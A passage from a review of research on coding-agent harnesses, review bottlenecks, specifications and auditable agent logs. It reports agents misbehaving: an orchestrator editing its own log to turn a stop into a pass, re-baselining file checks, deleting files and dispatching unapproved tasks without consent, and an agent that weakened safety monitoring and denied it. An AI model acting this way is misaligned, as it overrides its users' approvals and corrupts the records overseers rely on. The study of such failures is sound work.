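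So the harness wasted money with one model but was well worth its cost with the other. The test covers only one task. The harness also gave agents both information and checks, so it isn't clear which the cheaper model needed. A team can run the same comparison on its own work by first trying the task several times without the harness. If nearly every attempt succeeds, the harness needs some benefit other than a higher success rate to justify its cost. If only three in ten succeed, as with the cheaper model, a harness that makes every attempt succeed lowers the cost per solved task as long as each attempt costs less than about 3.3 times as much as before.

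## Whether faster agents lead to faster delivery

An agent's run is only one stage of delivery, alongside planning, review, integration and release. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time from start to release and review takes another 30%. An agent that codes three times as fast cuts coding to 10% of the original total, so the whole job takes 80% as long and delivery is 1.25 times as fast. But if the agent's code takes 50% longer to review, review grows to 45%, the total rises to 95%, and delivery is only about 1.05 times as fast.

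If coding takes 30% of delivery time and nothing else changed, even an agent that wrote code instantly would make delivery only 1.43 times as fast. Coding's share may be smaller than that. The newsletter RDEL cites research in which engineers spent about 14% of their week coding. At that share, making coding three times as fast would make the whole job 1.10 times as fast.

A constraint can therefore slow the agent down and still speed up delivery. In the example with slow review, suppose extra checks lengthen the coding stage from 10% to 15%. Delivery gets faster if the checks also cut review from 45% to below 40%, a reduction of more than a ninth. If they return review to its old length, delivery is 1.18 times as fast instead of 1.05 times.

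### Task times in METR's trials

METR (2026), a nonprofit research organization, has run two randomized trials comparing how long developers take to complete tasks with and without AI tools. In the first, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39%). According to Quartz, they believed AI had made them 20% faster. Their mistake is a reason for caution about teams' own estimates of speed-ups, such as OpenAI's claim to have built a product in a tenth of the usual time.

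The first result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is distinguishable from no effect.

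METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say how much more. Both trials timed single tasks, so neither could show whether software reached users sooner.

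### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI coding tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, then compared how each one's output changed.

Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised lines of code by 228%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code on the developer's machine, raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Unattended agents brought the combined increase in commits from 140% to 180%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for unattended agents because these agents can't release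 software themselves.

The table shows the combined effect of all three generations.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. With this value, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the output of the next stage by at most

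(1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ measures how strongly the stage depends on what it receives. If 1% more input raises the stage's output by 0.5%, θ is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.26. The formula assumes that people put the same effort into each stage as before. A team can do better by moving people from writing code to reviewing it.

The percentages are averages that weight every developer equally, so they can overstate the rise in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The effects were larger for less active developers. The release figures cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool. The researchers traced effects for about 30 weeks, so they would miss software that took longer to ship.

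Adoption wasn't random either, and developers may take up a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, so busy periods probably don't explain much of the increase.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

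The study doesn't show whether constraints help, because it had no comparison group of Claude Code users without a rules file. The researchers identified Claude Code users by their commits to a CLAUDE.md rules file, so all of the roughly 17,000 developers in that group had worked on one.

### The queue for review

Public repositories leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses companies' records of code changes, calendars and Jira issues. Jira is a program for tracking work, and a team resolves an issue when the finished work goes live. The paper compares early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

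The November 2026 revision of the paper added five months of data. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table shows both versions' estimates of the effects of adopting coding agents.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
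| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant increase | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August data ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. The November estimate is slightly above that limit, so we can no longer safely say that agents produce more code but no more finished work. Agents may have improved or firms may have adapted to them, but the set of firms also changed. Finished work still rose much less than code did.

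Much of the difference arises in review. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and the reviews themselves took longer. Reviewers also wrote 38.6% more comments per change. Firms put an estimated 22.7% less labor into coding and 43.4% more into review.

Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that when teams get much more code to review, most approve it without proper scrutiny. He changed his mind after seeing the new figures, because review became slower and more thorough, and reported bugs per developer didn't rise significantly. On this reading, the delay occurs because reviewers need time to catch faults. Woodruff adds that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

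*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), describes similar pressure inside one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, which the company took until the tenth month to reach. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. The gain was larger in repositories created since 2022, which fits Böckeler's expectation that older systems are harder for agents. Meanwhile, the load on each reviewer doubled, and within months of the announcement automated reviews covered more changes than human reviews did.

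### Constraints that could shorten review

Review time can grow faster than the number of changes, because changes wait for one another. In the simplest queueing model, if reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and *a* changes arrive, the average time from submission to approval is

1 / (10 − *a*) days.

Approval takes a quarter of a day at 6 changes a day and half a day at 8, so a third more changes double the time. Similarly, if automatic checks mean that fewer changes come back for a second review, and the load falls by an eighth, from 8 to 7 a day, approval takes a third less time.

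Teams can help reviewers by limiting the size of each change. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, found in earlier research that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average. But size probably explains only part of the delay. In the November results, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, which implies only about 6% more code in each, but active review of a change took 58.5% longer. A team that splits the same code into smaller changes would also still have to review all of it.

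Checks before review may therefore help more. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. A linter, a test or a checker like Wynter's can catch some of the faults before a reviewer sees them. But people still have to do some of the review because, according to Böckeler, no type of check reliably catches a misunderstood instruction.

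Reviewers also need to know the code. Woodruff reports that in 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with it. A team's review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the system. Automatic checks can save those people from making routine comments, but they don't increase the number of people who know the code. Automatic review also hasn't removed the queue so far. Approval slowed even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools by November, but it might have slowed more without them.

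In Chen and Stratton's simulations, as Woodruff describes them, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that such figures will tempt companies to approve more changes automatically without making the changes any safer. Approval times would fall just as they would if review had really improved, so a team can tell the difference only if it also tracks what happens after release, such as faults, outages and rework.

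### The work that constraints create

An approval step adds to the load on reviewers. An engineer whose company had outages due to AI-generated code told Chen and Stratton that it then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. That may be sensible, but it leaves fewer people to review the changes. In the queueing example, with 8 changes arriving each day, a drop in review capacity from 10 changes a day to 9 doubles the average approval time from half a day to a full day.

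Requiring a person to approve the plan before the agent starts also delays the work. Approval saves time overall if it prevents enough rework, since a reviewer can correct one line of a plan much faster than the code that follows from it. A team could avoid most of the waiting by requiring approval only for changes that are risky or hard to reverse.

Someone has to write the harness's checks, investigate false alarms and remove rules that no longer apply. Suppose this takes a team 20 hours a month and the harness saves 10 minutes of human time per pull request. The team would break even at 120 pull requests a month. Seven engineers working at the rate of OpenAI's team would merge that many in a week, while five at Orbital's rate on its older codebase would need about a month. A small team may therefore lose time on a harness that would save time for a large one. The 20 hours and 10 minutes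 are invented, and a real team may struggle to measure its own figures, as Orbital did.

### What people gain and pay for specifications

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the human side. It draws on interviews with 21 practitioners of spec-driven development, eight of whom had built tools for it, as well as Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories.

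Most practitioners said specifications made agents more reliable. Some reported less debugging and rework, or said they could give an agent longer tasks with less supervision. Writing a specification with an agent also helped some people work out what they wanted, because the agent asked questions and its draft exposed decisions they hadn't made. In a few organizations, product managers and other colleagues read the specifications too, which improved communication with developers.

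Practitioners couldn't separate these gains from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that runs with specifications took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Interviewees who delivered faster tended to credit AI in general. Some doubted that they saved any time, because checking the code took as many hours as before.

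Specifications also give people more to read. Several users found long, agent-written ones tiring, while some toolmakers said that reading a concise specification had replaced the harder job of reading code. Most users read specifications only in part or asked another agent to review them. In the public repositories, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on them. People may have discussed the files elsewhere. An approval step does little good if the approver hasn't read the specification.

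Specifications also take work to maintain. If a specification sets login sessions to expire after 30 minutes and a later change makes it 60, someone has to update the document, or the next agent may use the wrong number. Agarwal and colleagues found that 77.6% of the specifications they sampled contained details of how to build the software. Three-quarters of those included specifics such as classes, files or library versions, which can change even when the program's behavior doesn't. Some participants built their own checks to find outdated specifications, but these took effort and weren't always reliable. One command for comparing code with its specification worked only about half the time.

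Most practitioners limited this extra work by writing specifications for large new features and skipping them for small tasks, bug fixes and urgent repairs. Some people who introduced the method to a team on their own met resistance from colleagues. Agarwal et al. suggest this is partly because the person who writes a specification does the extra work, while whoever changes the code later gets the benefit.

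People may be most useful in deciding what counts as correct. Most participants who set or checked acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't describe verification as a problem. That is only an association among a few volunteers, but it fits Liang and colleagues' experiment, in which tests based on human-written requirements greatly improved the applications that agents built.

None of these studies compares delivery times between teams with a project harness and similar teams without one. The research on specifications that Agarwal and colleagues cite doesn't make that comparison either. The largest study, of 88,052 pull requests, identified spec-driven work by signs such as linked issues and design documents, and the others covered four projects, 14 students or the researchers' own systems. Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment in which three groups work on the same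 tasks. One would write a specification and give it to the agent, another would write one but withhold it from the agent, and the third would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, any benefit would come from thinking the task through, and a team could get it without maintaining the specification.

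## What auditability requires and how far agent logs supply it

A fault can be discovered weeks after an agent caused it, and an audit then depends on whatever records the harness kept. Rerunning the agent won't recover what those records leave out, because runs with the same setup often take different steps.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what those records must contain. It argues that an audit has to answer five questions and that a gap in any answer leaves the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy.

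### Five questions about one database change

Suppose a team asks an agent to remove unused columns from a database. The agent deletes the `discount_code` column from the orders table. The next day, the billing report fails. Company policy requires a named person to approve the exact change before it reaches the live database.

In the first version of the story, the auditor has only the chat transcript, in which the agent reports removing an unused column and the user replies "looks good". In the second, the auditor also has the harness's record of approvals, versions and results.

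| Dimension | Auditor's question | Chat transcript only | Harness that records approvals, versions and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What did the agent do? | It removed a column, but the exact command and the database are missing | The exact change, the database, the schema before and after, and the result |
| Coverage of the whole task | In what circumstances? | Only the final success appears | A failed attempt on a test copy, a rewrite, an approval and a second attempt |
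| Checkable policies | Did it follow the rules? | Impossible to decide, because "looks good" may refer to an earlier version | Possible to decide, because the approval has a time and names a version |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | The user and an unspecified agent | The approver and the agent that ran the command, but perhaps not the subagent that wrote it |
| Intact evidence | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the file could have edited it | No better, unless the harness also protects its records |

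A log can record an action, such as a deletion, without the details an auditor needs to reconstruct it. It is harder to judge whether the log covers the whole task. If it shows no failed attempts, either none occurred or the harness didn't record them. The harness can reduce this doubt by marking the start and end of each phase.

A policy check has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record is too incomplete to tell. One missing field can make a whole group of rules impossible to check. For example, if the harness never stores approval times, nobody can check any rule about prior approval. Such gaps are common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a policy checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

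The framework covers only rules that software can check, such as "no change to the live schema without approval", and not rules like "don't delete data that customers still need". An agent can follow every checkable rule and still break the billing report. The harness's records would then show that a person approved deleting a column still in use, so the team would know to improve its approval step.

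### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels. At level 0, someone can change an entry without leaving any sign. At level 1, the log accepts only additions. Level 2 links the entries with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

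hash of record *n* = H(contents of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

Suppose record 41 contains the schema change at 14:02, and record 42 contains the approval at 14:05, three minutes too late. Someone then changes the approval time to 13:55. This edit changes the hash of record 42, so it no longer matches the copy stored in record 43. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch at that point.

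Someone who controls the whole log can hide the edit by recalculating the hash of record 42 and every record after it. A signature prevents this if someone else holds the signing key. Regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party also exposes the edit, because the recalculated chain won't match the outside copy. The copy also shows whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with no broken links. Shah and Kathrotia cite Agent Flight Recorder, which can post such hashes to a public ledger. On artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records.

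A hash chain protects only what the harness wrote down. It can't be used to detect that a record was false from the start, or that the agent acted through a channel the harness doesn't log. Shah and Kathrotia address the first problem by having harness code write the records, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Their design doesn't solve the problem of unlogged channels.

Regulators increasingly expect logs of this kind. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Most coding agents probably don't count as high-risk, but the systems they help to build may. A full log can also expose passwords and customers' data, and privacy laws may limit what a company can keep. One remedy is to put only hashes and identifiers in the main log and store the full text where few people can read it.

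### Is it practical to make agents auditable?

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three studies, which cover the time before an agent runs, while it runs, and afterwards.

For the first, Nian and colleagues used a security scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanning tool reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a function accepted input from the model without validating it. Only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. They argue that a system this insecure is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. But the connection is loose, because a security weakness doesn't mean that a log is missing, and OpenHands keeps a permanent one.

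The second study measured how much delay it adds to check and record each action before it happens. A program called Aegis intercepts a tool call, scans its arguments for signs of danger and compares it with the team's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. By comparison, a single model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

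Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a session with 85 tool calls would raise about one false alarm. The checks would add about 0.7 seconds to the whole session, but a person might take minutes to deal with the alarm, so holding actions for approval can delay work far more than recording them. Aegis's records identify the agent that made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it.

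The third study tested how much an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. Its method slightly alters each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. After the researchers removed every agent's name from the record, it scored 21.5 to 24.5% on identifying the responsible agents, compared with 0 to 4.2% for other methods. Those scores are too low to settle a dispute about blame. The agents also have to use the keys from the start. In the database example, the method might identify the agent that wrote the command, but it couldn't show whether anyone had approved the command.

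Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves and haven't yet audited a deployed system from start to finish. Their most convincing result is that recording adds little delay. They measured the delay directly, and users would hardly notice it even if the true figure were ten times as high. They also propose that every agent come with a short card listing the answers to the five questions and what happens if the logs are lost.

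### Finding the step that caused a failure

An auditor may also want to know which step caused a failure. A complete log contains that step, but someone still has to find it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether models can. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems answering real-world questions. For each failure, the model must find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes on each, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

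The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short traces, which average 9 steps, and in 35.7% of the long ones, which average 29. The figure for long traces appears to come from only 28 failures, so it is rough.

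Organizing the trace also helps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model work out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace the failure back along those links. With three different models, this method found the step that caused the failure in 48.9 to 52.7% of the Who&When cases, compared with 14.7 to 17.9% when the same models read the whole trace at once.

Higher scores on newer benchmarks can be misleading. Deng and colleagues scored 76 to 80% on part of Who&When Pro, a benchmark made by planting errors in agent runs. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies cues in that benchmark that let simple predictors match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps with each other. Rules that always guess the first, middle or last step can score well without using the trace's content, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*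 (2026) recommends comparing every method with them.

Naming the wrong step may still be useful if it is close to the fault. *VERSE* (2026) planted one fault in each of 1,354 traces. Its system named the exact step in 36.9% of them and came within one step in 57.3%. When the fault was the deletion of a crucial edit, the system named the exact step only 4.4% of the time but came within one step 87.8% of the time. A person who started reading at the suggested step would usually have found the fault.

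Traces of coding agents are especially long. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labeled 841 errors in 148 traces, some from work on research questions and some from an agent fixing SWE-bench bugs. The best model identified both the location and the type of an error only 11% of the time. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 read each trace as a whole, it scored 14.6% on the research traces and 1.4% on the coding traces. When software had it judge each step separately, it scored 61.6% on the research traces and 63.8% on the coding traces.

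Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that evaluates agents. Their measure is also lenient in that it counts how many of the reported errors were real but ignores errors the judge missed. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it fits the DeFA result that models do better when they don't have to take in a whole trace at once. According to *CoLFA* (2026), decisive errors tend to occur earlier in traces from SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2 than in other traces, so reading only the end of a trace is not a good shortcut.

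### Whom to blame

Which step counts as the decisive error also depends on the definition used. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) labeled 220 failures, including 44 from SWE-agent, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Suppose one agent writes a harmful schema change and a reviewing agent approves it. The definition in Who&When places the decisive error with the first agent, but Chen and colleagues assign it to the reviewer, because the system could still have recovered at that point. Their annotators also disagreed fairly often about the exact step before they discussed their labels (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement).

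For these reasons, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a model's answer as a proposal. A team can use it to group minor failures or choose where to look first, but a named person should decide when the answer would assign responsibility to part of an organization or change a reported result.

### What standard traces leave out

Chen and colleagues also tested how the log's contents affect diagnosis. An agent that searched the full traces found the right step in 30% of the failures. When they removed the system description and the agents' inputs, leaving only the agents' outputs, it found the right step in 17%. Who&When's logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably explained from them, so some of the low scores on that benchmark may be due to missing evidence. Letting the searching agent rerun the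 system from a suspected step raised its accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that, beyond recording inputs and outputs, the harness write a transfer record whenever information moves between the prompt, the session history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. Each record identifies what went in, what came out, where the information came from and which approval applied.

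In the database example, suppose the user had told the agent never to touch the table of orders. Sixty steps later, the harness compacts the history, and the shorter version omits that instruction. The agent then deletes the column. A log of tool calls contains the deletion but not the reason the agent ignored the user. A transfer record lists the user's instructions before and after the compaction, so the auditor can see where the instruction disappeared.

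To test the idea, Shah and Kathrotia planted six kinds of fault in 120 runs. The faults included instructions lost in compaction, approvals the agent reused after a rollback, and subagents that exceeded their permissions. The table shows how often each type of record led to the exact step where the fault began.

| Record | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's activity (OpenTelemetry) | 10.8% |
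| Log of tool calls | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
| Transfer records without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
| Transfer records without approvals and snapshot identifiers | 65.0% |
| Transfer records without before-and-after comparisons | 83.3% |

The links between inputs and outputs were the most valuable part, which is consistent with Deng and colleagues' success with reconstructed links. If the harness records these links, a model doesn't have to infer them.

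The 98.3% is not comparable with the scores on Who&When, because Shah and Kathrotia designed the records to capture these kinds of fault and then planted the faults themselves. An ordinary coding failure may involve no faulty transfer. If an agent reads the right file, keeps every instruction and still misdiagnoses the bug, the transfer records will show only that all the information arrived. The experiment shows that standard traces lack the evidence for some important faults, but not that better records would explain most failures.

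Records of actions are also more dependable than records of reasons. Harness code can record what an agent read and did, but any reasons come from the model, which may misreport them, as Shah and Kathrotia warn. A harness can prove that an agent read a file and then deleted the column. It can also store the agent's explanation of why it thought the column was unused, but it can't confirm that the explanation is accurate.

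### Using traces to improve a harness

Traces can also help a team improve its harness, as they did at LangChain. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process with three agents, all running GPT-5.4. The first attempted the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. The second read the traces and wrote a report on why each attempt had failed or succeeded, with the traces attached. The third used the reports to edit the harness.

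The process left its own audit trail. For each edit, the third agent recorded the evidence, the suspected cause, and which tasks it expected the edit to fix or break. The system tested those predictions in the next round and reversed edits that hadn't worked. The editing agent could not change the logs or the program that checked the results, so it couldn't improve its score by tampering.

Over ten rounds, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks out of 89. This probably overstates the benefit, because Lin and colleagues picked the best version and measured it on the same tasks they had used to develop it. On SWE-bench Verified, the revised harness solved 75.6% of tasks, up from 75.2% with the original, and used 12% fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues didn't test the editing agent without the reports, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from making the traces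 readable.

The agent's predictions give a better idea of what it learned from the traces. When it predicted that an edit would fix a task, it was right 33.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for random predictions. It was much worse at predicting which tasks an edit would break. Of the tasks it expected to break, 11.8% did, compared with 5.6% for random predictions, and it foresaw 11.1% of the tasks that broke. A team that edits its harness after reading a trace therefore still has to rerun the tasks that used to pass.

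## What audit trails of constrained agents have shown

Spec-driven development is supposed to produce an audit trail as a by-product, since the agent leaves behind approved plans, task lists and the results of checks. Abdo and Brom examined the trail from a spec-driven workflow they had designed for Claude Code. They studied everything they did with its final version between 11 September and the end of October 2026, which came to nine features, or planned pieces of work, in seven projects. Four of the features were software, and the other five were books and research documents, including the paper itself. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks.

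### Six stages and a file check

The workflow has six stages. The agent writes a record of decisions, a specification, a plan and a task list, then carries out the tasks and archives the documents. The user must approve each document before the next stage starts. A reviewer agent, which can read files but not change them, checks each document for a fixed list of defects specific to that stage.

During the fifth stage, the main agent acts as an orchestrator. It gives each task to a new agent, the executor, with a list of the files the executor may change. Before the work starts, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder. After each block of tasks, it makes a new inventory and looks for changes that no completed task declared. For example, if the tasks so far list only `solver.f90` but `settings.txt` has also changed, the orchestrator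 must record the change and stop.

Claude Code enforces the reviewer's read-only access. Nearly all the other controls are written rules that the model has to carry out itself, even though they are meant to constrain it.

### What the file checks recorded

The logs contain 247 file checks. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of them, and the check stopped work four times.

| Cause of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | Times the check stopped work |
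|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync software changed or created files | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator made a change outside any task, usually at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A command for verifying a task rebuilt files that the task hadn't listed | 1 | 0 |
| The executor ran a syntax check that nobody had asked for | 1 | 1 |

Most of the alarms therefore had nothing to do with an agent exceeding its task. In one case, the sync software had only set the modification times of two scripts to earlier ones. A check that compared file contents would probably not have raised an alarm. Abdo and Brom suggest such a check but haven't tested it.

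The count of 11 is also too low, because the orchestrator logged some undeclared changes as clean. For example, it deleted the sync software's files without asking, although the rules prohibited it from undoing changes on its own. It also regenerated results outside any task. At least three times, it took a new starting inventory that included changes made outside the tasks, so later checks couldn't detect them. Abdo and Brom describe these cases but don't count them, because it is debatable whether a change the user had authorized was undeclared.

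The executor mostly kept to its declared files. We can't tell whether the constraints were the reason, because the study has no comparison group of agents working without the file lists or the checks. The executor also broke rules that the check doesn't cover. In one feature, it deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation and refactored code it hadn't been asked to change.

### An agent that writes its own log

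The main weakness of this audit trail is that the audited agent also writes the log. The orchestrator runs the check, judges the result, records it and decides whether to stop. In one book project, it found an undeclared change and logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived, but the orchestrator still went on to the next block without any message from the authors.

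Abdo and Brom could reconstruct this because they had Claude Code's transcript of the session. If the script had worked, the log would have shown an ordinary pass. This single case can't show how common such edits are. Abdo and Brom couldn't consult transcripts for the other ten flagged checks, so readers have to rely mainly on the orchestrator's own account of them.

Many other records are missing. Transcripts of the main agent survive for only three of the seven projects, and for one of those they cover only the first feature. Of 132 known calls to the reviewer agent, 21 have no surviving report. The orchestrator saved inventories for whole rounds of work but not for each block, so nobody can recompute the 247 checks. Claude Code wrote the logs and, under the authors' direction, also analyzed them for the paper.

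*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends logging observations, such as a command's exit status, separately from a model's interpretations of them. The orchestrator's verdict that all changes were declared is an interpretation, while the inventories taken before and after a block are observations that anyone could compare again. Abdo and Brom propose that ordinary software save an inventory for every block, compare the inventories and impose a stop that the model can't override, but this too is untested. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, which shows why agents must not be able to alter such records.

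Even an incomplete trail can explain a failure. In the same book project, the orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took their ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the orchestrator still edited them and sent them out within two minutes, without asking the authors. The authors later objected and ordered it to restore the figures. An auditor can see from these records exactly where the approval process failed.

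### What the reviewer agent found

In the four projects with surviving reports, the reviewer agent examined 20 documents. In 15 of them, including every specification and every task list, its first review reported at least one blocking defect, which the agent had to fix before handing the document over. The most common defects were technical claims without evidence, subjective success criteria, and tests that nobody could run as written. Catching these early could help an auditor, because they would make the work harder to check later. But nobody verified the findings, and the reviewer may have been too strict. It reported no defects in only 5 of 111 reviews, although its instructions describe a clean report as the usual outcome.

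The workflow specifies one review per document. In the three projects with transcripts, the orchestrator often ordered more, and these re-reviews used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of the 51 re-reviews followed a report with no blocking defects, and those 30 used about half of the tokens. Six of these 30 reported a new blocking defect. The reviewer may have missed these defects earlier, or revisions made since the previous review may have introduced them. Abdo and Brom suggest showing the user what each re-review would cost and letting them decide whether to run it.

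The reviewer was also less independent than the design intended. It was supposed to receive only the document's location and stage, but in 39 of 81 recorded prompts the orchestrator added other text, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier defects.

### A refactoring with published logs

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a single large change to a coding tool with 717,725 lines of code. Abenhaïm published more than 1,500 pages of the change's specification and session logs. The tool relied on a panel staying open while the model was responding. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel, reopen it and find the response still arriving, with nothing lost or repeated. No existing test covered this behavior.

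The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, first wrote a specification. Over 14 rounds, new sessions of the same agent checked the specification against the existing code and corrected the specification. After the agent had written the new code and fixed its compilation and test errors, it was checked against the final specification in another 17 rounds. The rounds ended when two in a row turned up nothing to correct. By then the agent had made about 85 corrections to the specification and 116 to the code, and no person had yet run the program. The change affected 189 files. The operation, including some preparatory work, took three days and cost $2,430.

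When Abenhaïm ran the program, it worked as specified, and no bugs appeared in about thirty later sessions. This is encouraging because nobody had reviewed the code. But Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent, and there was no comparison run without the repeated checks. The 201 "defects" include ambiguities and departures from the planned architecture, and the agent decided what counted as one. The total includes an estimated 25 or so from five rounds whose lists were destroyed by a technical problem.

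The number of faults found in each round didn't fall steadily either. The fifth round of code checks found 2 and the eighth found 13. The fifteenth found 10, just before the two rounds that found none. A round that finds few or no faults is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct, and two such rounds are only somewhat stronger evidence.

Outsiders can see in the published logs what the agent reported in each round, and can check the totals. But the program's source code is private, so they can't check whether a reported defect was real or whether the correction fixed it. They can only download the finished program and try it.

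### Approvals through a person's account

A GitHub approval identifies the account that gave it, but agents can use people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports the consequences at Bashi AI, a London startup that analyzes confidential financial documents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines controls over matters such as security. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, which acted through Manji's GitHub account.

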